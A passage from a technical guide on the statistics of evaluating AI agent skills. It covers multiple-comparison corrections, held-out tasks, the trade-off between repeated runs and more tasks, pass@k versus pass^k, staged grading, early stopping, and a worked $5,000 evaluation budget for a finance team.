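Reusing tasks creates the same dependence. *SkillBrowser* (2026), a study of a method for choosing which skills an agent sees, pools results from several models on the same tasks. Only its method succeeded in 646 cases and only a rival succeeded in 440, which gives p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper warns that this p-value doesn't account for the repeated tasks. Similarly, running 20 tasks three times doesn't produce 60 independent results.

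### Choosing the best of several versions

Suppose the finance team writes eight versions of its skill, tries them all on the same 20 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. If every version has a true pass rate of 50% and their results are independent, the best of the eight will pass about 66% of the tasks on average, and the extra 16 points are luck. In practice, the versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it.

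Arawjo demonstrates the problem with real data. A small model, gemma3:1b, sorted 120 customer-support tickets into categories under eight prompts. Arawjo then drew 20 of the tickets at random, 5,000 times, and each time picked the prompt that scored highest on those 20. In 43% of the draws, that prompt was not the one that scored highest on all 120 tickets.

The figure shows that scoring highest among eight prompts on 20 items is weak evidence that a prompt is the best. It doesn't measure how much harm a wrong choice does. Picking the second-best prompt does little harm if it is almost as good as the best.

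Testing every pair of eight prompts takes 28 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁸ = 76%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If the team compares eight versions only with the baseline, the threshold becomes 0.05/8 = 0.00625. In an exact McNemar test, a version would then need at least nine gains and no regressions, which is a lift of 45 percentage points on 20 tasks.

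The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for confidence intervals, is almost the same. It widens each of the 28 intervals from 95% to about 99.8%, so that all 28 contain their true differences at least 95% of the time. In the demonstration, at least one widened Bonett–Price interval missed its true difference in only 0.6% of draws, compared with about 90% for widened bootstrap intervals. However, widening the intervals leaves them with low power to detect real differences when there are few tickets. With 20 tickets, the intervals identified the worst prompt as worse than another in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets this rose to 97%, although that may be optimistic because the 80 came from the same 120 tickets used to define the true differences.

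*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Bonferroni is valid for any set of tests, though it is stricter than necessary when their results are correlated. The paper wrongly gives as one reason for its preference that Bonferroni assumes independent tests. Of the paper's 23 comparisons, four had p below 0.05. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, one of these was borderline and the other three were no longer significant.

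Corrections tell a team how cautious to be, but the winning version's score is still too high. To get an unbiased estimate, the team has to run the winner on fresh held-out tasks, which played no part in writing, revising or choosing the skill:

1. Use the 20 existing tasks to compare the versions and improve them.
2. Choose one version and stop changing it.
3. Run that version and the baseline on new tasks, such as next month's requests.
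4. Report the lift on the new tasks only.

Luck on the original 20 tasks cannot raise the score on the new ones. The final step is also a single comparison, so the ordinary 0.05 threshold applies however many versions the team tried. Rerunning the old tasks would be less effective. New runs remove the luck of individual attempts, as they did for Zhang and Long's rule for skipping skills, but the chosen version may still happen to suit those tasks.

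The same rule applies to a team with only one version of the skill. If someone reads the failed transcripts and revises the skill, those tasks no longer provide an independent test. Once the team uses the held-out results to revise the skill again, it needs new tasks.

### What small evaluations are good for

A few dozen tasks are enough to detect a very large effect. If an agent passes none of ten form-filling tasks without a skill and nine with it, the exact test gives p = 0.004. Small evaluations can also rule out large harm. The lower end of the finance team's interval is −2 points, so a skill that lowered the pass rate by 20 points would be very unlikely to produce these results.

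The team may not need a statistically significant result to make a sensible decision. If it considers every possible balance of gains and regressions equally likely before the test, six gains and one regression imply a probability of about 96% that the skill causes more gains than regressions. The probability would be lower for someone who expects most skills to do nothing. If the skill is cheap and easy to remove, the team could reasonably install it for a trial and collect the trial's requests as new tasks. If it is expensive or hard to reverse, the team should run the larger evaluation first.

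Small evaluations are also good at revealing common faults. If a fault affects a share f of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 independent tasks is 1 − (1 − f)²⁰. This is 88% for a fault that affects one task in ten, and 64% for one that affects one in twenty. A single example can be enough to act on. If a transcript shows that the skill contains an instruction to overwrite the original data, the team can correct it without knowing how often the error occurs.

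Finding no fault is much weaker evidence. If none of the 20 runs with the skill damages a workbook, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, all 20 runs would be clean about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 independent tasks with no damage.

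## Dividing a budget between tasks, repeated runs and grading

The finance team could reduce the uncertainty in its result by collecting more tasks, running each one several times or having accountants read more of the workbooks. All three cost money, and each reduces a different kind of error.

### What an evaluation costs

The main costs are agent runs, judge calls, expert grading and the writing of tasks. Kevin and colleagues give the number of agent runs as a product:

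runs = 2 conditions × skills × harnesses × tasks × repeats

The finance team's first test took 40 runs. Testing three skills in two harnesses, with 20 tasks per skill and five repeats, would take 1,200.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens per run. Princeton University's accompanying public ranking, also called *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, has since grown to 26,597 runs, and its maintainers have paused adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. The ranking lists what each agent cost on each benchmark. Dividing that cost by the number of tasks, which Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) provides, gives the cost per run. The article also covers PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate research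 papers.

| Benchmark and agent | Runs | Model fees | Fees per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | $87 | $1.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | $506 | $10.12 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | $1,351 | $27.03 |
| PaperBench, o1 | 20 | about $8,000 | about $400 |

The two SWE-Agent configurations both solved 68% of the issues, but one cost 2.7 times as much as the other. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on its selection of Princeton's benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass of an expensive model over SWE-bench Multimodal, and a paired evaluation needs two such passes.

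Token prices alone are a poor guide to the cost of a run, because an agent resends its growing conversation to the model at every step. Providers charge much less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A run with 600,000 input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 10,000 output tokens would cost $0.87, compared with $3.30 without caching. The same run with MiniMax M2.7 would cost about $0.06 with caching.

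Judging can cost as much as the runs. In *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026), the judge used 5.0 million of the 11.3 million tokens spent on 870 short agent runs. Grading one PaperBench attempt costs $66 with o3-mini as the judge and would cost about $830 with o1, twice as much as the attempt.

Expert time is even more expensive for most tasks. At $60 an hour, an hour-long expert comparison like those in GDPval would cost as much as 33 runs at the leaderboard's average price. None of these published figures includes the cost of writing tasks, which may be a small team's largest expense.

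### How much identical runs vary

In the ten repeats by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation of an agent's score on 500 software issues was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The median implies that a single run on a single issue has a variance of about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, and the range implies variances from 0.02 to 0.16. The largest possible variance is 0.25, for tasks that an agent passes exactly half the time.

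An agent's results vary much more on some tasks than on others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted each of 32 combinations of task and simulated user five times under identical conditions. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code gave mixed results on 33 of 107 tasks. One model in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) scored 0.80 on an expense-report task in one run and 0.10 in another. A single unstable task can decide a small comparison. In one comparison described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the leading configuration was ahead by 0.054 on average and by 0.300 on one task. There were no repeated runs to show whether the advantage on that task would recur.

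Lifts also vary between repeated runs. Kevin and colleagues tested 88 combinations of skill and harness twice. Across combinations, the standard deviation between the two lifts had a median of 0.03 and a mean of 0.07, compared with an average lift of 0.21. The mean is higher because a minority of combinations were very unstable.

The October 2026 study *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* ran each of 994 tasks five times with each of six kinds of skill, a total of 29,820 runs, and five or ten times without a skill. On the 514 support tasks, the best kind of skill raised the pass rate by 3.8 points from 48.9%, but even in an evaluation this large, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.5 to 6.1 points.

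Repeats cannot average out a change in the model itself. In a pilot for the same study, an agent without skills passed 33.8% of its attempts at 24 consulting tasks in earlier runs and 25.8% in new ones. This drop is larger than any gain in the study's main results, though chance may explain part of it. A team should therefore alternate between runs with and without the tool.

### Where repeats stop helping

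Let τ² be the variance of the true lift from task to task, and σ² the variance of a single run's score on a given task. With n tasks and k runs of each task per condition,

variance of the average lift = (τ² + 2σ²/k) / n

The factor of 2 accounts for run-to-run noise in both conditions. With one run per condition, the numerator is the same variance used to calculate the number of tasks needed with single runs. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

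Take τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.15, and suppose a team can afford 200 runs:

- 20 tasks × 5 repeats: standard error = √[(0.04 + 0.06)/20] = 0.071
- 100 tasks × 1 repeat: standard error = √[(0.04 + 0.30)/100] = 0.058

If new tasks are free, 100 tasks are a better choice than 20. With only 20 tasks, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of √(0.04/20) = 0.045.

The σ² of 0.15 is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The confidence intervals in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* give a rough range for τ². With five runs per task using the skill and ten without it, the variance of the measured lift per task is τ² + σ²(1/5 + 1/10). For skills written from successful runs as step-by-step plans, that variance is about 0.11 in a bank's IT support, 0.04 in consulting support and 0.02 in investment banking. Since σ² must be between 0 and 0.25, τ² was at least about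 0.04 in IT support and at most about 0.02 in investment banking. A τ² of 0.04 is therefore plausible, but τ² depends heavily on the kind of work.

Some studies conclude that repeating runs is hardly worth the money. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each with two prompts. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 80% of the variance in one test to differences between questions, and recommends adding questions first.

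Both studies' advice to skip repeats is weak guidance for measuring lift. Their results are for one model's score, which varies between tasks partly because some tasks are harder than others. A paired comparison cancels much of that difference in difficulty, so run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. With the values above, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for the lift by 1 − √(0.04/0.34) = 66%. Both studies also used single answers, which may vary less than long agent runs.

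### The best number of repeats

Suppose writing a task costs c and a run costs r, including its grading. Each task then costs c + 2kr, and a budget B pays for n = B/(c + 2kr) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives

variance = [τ²c + 4σ²r + 2krτ² + 2σ²c/k] / B

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

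k = √(σ²c / (τ²r))

With τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.15, the best number of runs per condition is about two if a task costs as much as a run, and about nine if it costs 20 times as much. If tasks are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run. Zhou and colleagues derived the same rule for single scores and found that the exact number matters little. In one of their examples, the optimum was 16 repeats, but using five widened the interval by only 1.3%.

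If only the listed tasks matter, for example because the team will use the skill only for the same 20 monthly reports, differences in lift between tasks are no longer a source of error, and the variance is 2σ²/(kn). There is no reason to write more tasks, so the whole budget can go to repeats. For 20 tasks with five repeats, the standard error is 0.055 instead of 0.071.

Bjarnason and colleagues' advice on repeats also applies here, because they account only for run-to-run noise. They recommend running each agent over the 500 issues nine times to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 times to detect a 1-point improvement.

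When the task list is fixed, it helps to give more runs to tasks with unstable results than to tasks that always pass or always fail. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports that this reduced the variance by 12.8 to 33.6% on average, for budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task. But with only three or four runs per task, a team can hardly tell which tasks are unstable. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeats, then uses disagreement between repeats of the same task to bound the error. The intervals are narrower when the repeats agree. On a programming benchmark, they were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling with the same number of outputs.

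The analysis also has to match the question. Zhou and colleagues show that treating repeated runs as separate problems makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for conclusions about a fixed list.

### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs also let you measure reliability. The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. In an example from Anthropic, an agent passes a task 75% of the time, so pass^3 is 0.75³ ≈ 42% and pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

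A team should use pass@k if the agent can try again and a person or program can recognize a good result. It should use pass^k if the agent has to get the same job right every time. A skill can affect the two measures very differently. If it raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 90%, pass@3 rises from 87.5% to 99.9%, but pass^3 rises from 12.5% to 72.9%.

These formulas work for one task at a time, and applying them to an average pass rate gives wrong answers. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study had an average pass rate of 34.4%. Treating every task as if it had this rate would give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solved some issues and almost never solved others. The correct method calculates both metrics for each task and then averages them. For s successes in m runs of a task,

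pass@k = 1 − C(m − s, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(s, k)/C(m, k)

ACES, a framework by Kevin and colleagues, can skip the remaining attempts at a task once one passes. This saves money if the team wants only pass@k, but it leaves no data for pass^k. It also inflates the average pass rate. If an agent passes a task half the time and gets up to three attempts, the expected share of successes among the completed attempts is 67%.

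### Grading in stages

Kevin and colleagues run their cheapest checks first. Automatic rules check every changed skill document, and an LLM judge rates documents on request. Release candidates and risky changes also get paired agent runs, which the document checks cannot replace.

A team can grade the outputs of an evaluation in the same order:

1. A program checks the required assertions on every run. A run that fails one needs no further grading.
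2. An LLM judge grades qualities that programs cannot check, such as clarity, on the remaining outputs.
3. People grade a random sample of the tasks that reached the judge, in both conditions, and the team uses their labels to correct the judge's scores.

The first stage can bias the results of the second. If the skill lets the agent complete harder tasks, the judge will see workbooks for those tasks only from runs with the skill. Those workbooks may be less clear, which would make the skill seem to worsen the work. The judge should therefore compare only tasks with a passing output in both conditions, and the team should report how many there were.

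Running fewer tasks also saves money. Hugging Face describes a filter by the researcher Franck Ndzomga that keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. It cuts the cost of ranking agents by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the order. It is less suitable for measuring lift, because it removes tasks that the agent already passes, where a skill cannot help, and tasks that it almost never passes, where a skill may help most. The lift on the remaining tasks could be higher or lower than on the team's everyday work.

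### Stopping early

Adding tasks after a disappointing result raises the false-positive rate, and so does checking the p-value after every few tasks and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05.

Suppose the team repeats the exact McNemar test after every discordant pair. If the skill has no effect, the team will find a "significant" difference by the 20th discordant pair in 10.7% of evaluations, compared with 4.1% if it tests only once, after the 20th. If it keeps adding pairs and testing indefinitely, it will eventually get a significant result.

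Changing the analysis after seeing the results has a similar effect. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), LLM analysts tried ten analyses of data with no real effect and saw the p-value after each one. They reported false positives in 9.6 to 12.5% of experiments. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9%.

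Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence. Many use an e-process, which *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets at fair odds on whether the next discordant pair will be a gain or a regression. If the skill has no effect, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. In general, a test that rejects "no effect" when the amount reaches 1/α has a false-positive rate of at most α, no matter when the evaluator stops (*CELEUS*, 2026).

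One simple strategy gives the gambler, after D discordant pairs of which G are gains,

2ᴰ / [(D + 1) × C(D, G)]

For the finance team's six gains and one regression, this is 128/(8 × 7) = $2.29, far short of $20. To reach $20 with no regressions, the team would need 8 gains instead of the 6 required by a single planned test. With one regression it would need 11 instead of 8, and with two it would need 14 instead of 10.

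Planning a small number of checks keeps the number of extra tasks low. With two equally spaced checks, a p-value threshold of about 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5% and requires at most about a tenth more tasks than a single test.

A team can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which condition is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops adding runs when the interval around a score is narrow enough or has almost stopped narrowing. In nine tests, mostly with 200 items and ten runs of each, it cut the number of runs by 57 to 97%, and the scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

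However, these were scores of single models on questions and writing tasks, not measures of how much a tool improves an agent's score, and a test with fewer repeats would have fewer runs to save. In the pass-or-fail test where the model scored about 50%, the remaining runs were too few for the program's target five-point interval, so the second rule probably ended the test. The tasks also need to be in random order, because a series of easy tasks at the start would make the early score misleading.

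### A plan for $5,000

Suppose the finance team has $5,000. A run costs $2, including the program's checks, and a judge call costs $0.20. Writing a task with its assertions and reference solution costs $40 in employee time, and having an accountant compare two workbooks costs $10.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the 20 existing tasks | 120 runs | $240 |
| Revising the skill on the same tasks | 160 runs | $320 |
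| Judge comparisons during revision | 200 calls | $40 |
| New tasks | 50 tasks | $2,000 |
| Final test | 500 runs | $1,000 |
| Blind comparisons by accountants | 100 comparisons | $1,000 |
| Reserve for crashed runs and faulty tasks | | $400 |

In a pilot, the team runs each existing task three times in each condition. If a task passes a share p of its k runs in one condition, the estimated run variance is p(1 − p) × k/(k − 1). Averaging these variances over all tasks and both conditions gives an estimate of σ². Subtracting 2σ²/k from the variance of the measured lifts gives an estimate of τ². With 20 tasks, both estimates are rough.

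**Number of repeats.** If the pilot gives σ² = 0.15 and τ² = 0.04, the $3,000 for new tasks and final runs could pay for any of these designs:

| Runs per condition | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 57 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 39 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 30 | 0.045 |

The formula gives k = √(0.15 × 40/(0.04 × 2)) = 8.7. The team chooses five runs per task, which is almost as precise as nine and covers 11 more tasks. If τ² is 0.08 rather than 0.04, five runs are slightly better than nine.

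For the final test, the team stops changing the skill and writes the first 25 tasks, each from a different workbook. It runs them in both conditions, alternating between the two, and tests the result at the 0.029 threshold. If the result is significant, the team can stop and save $1,500. Otherwise it writes and runs the other 25 tasks and tests all 50 at the same threshold. If the true lift is 25 points, the first test will detect it more than nine times in ten. Each task contributes one number, its average lift over the five runs, so the team uses a t-test instead of McNemar's test.

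When a task has passing workbooks in both conditions, a program randomly picks one from each condition. Two accountants compare the workbooks for clarity, viewing them in opposite orders. The budget covers human comparisons for all 50 tasks, so the final test doesn't need an LLM judge.

With a single planned test, this design would have an 80% chance of detecting a lift of 12.5 points. The early check raises the lift needed for the same chance to about 13 points. With the original 20 tasks and one run each, it would be 34 points. Detecting a lift of 5 points would take about 314 tasks, and the tasks and runs alone would cost almost $19,000.
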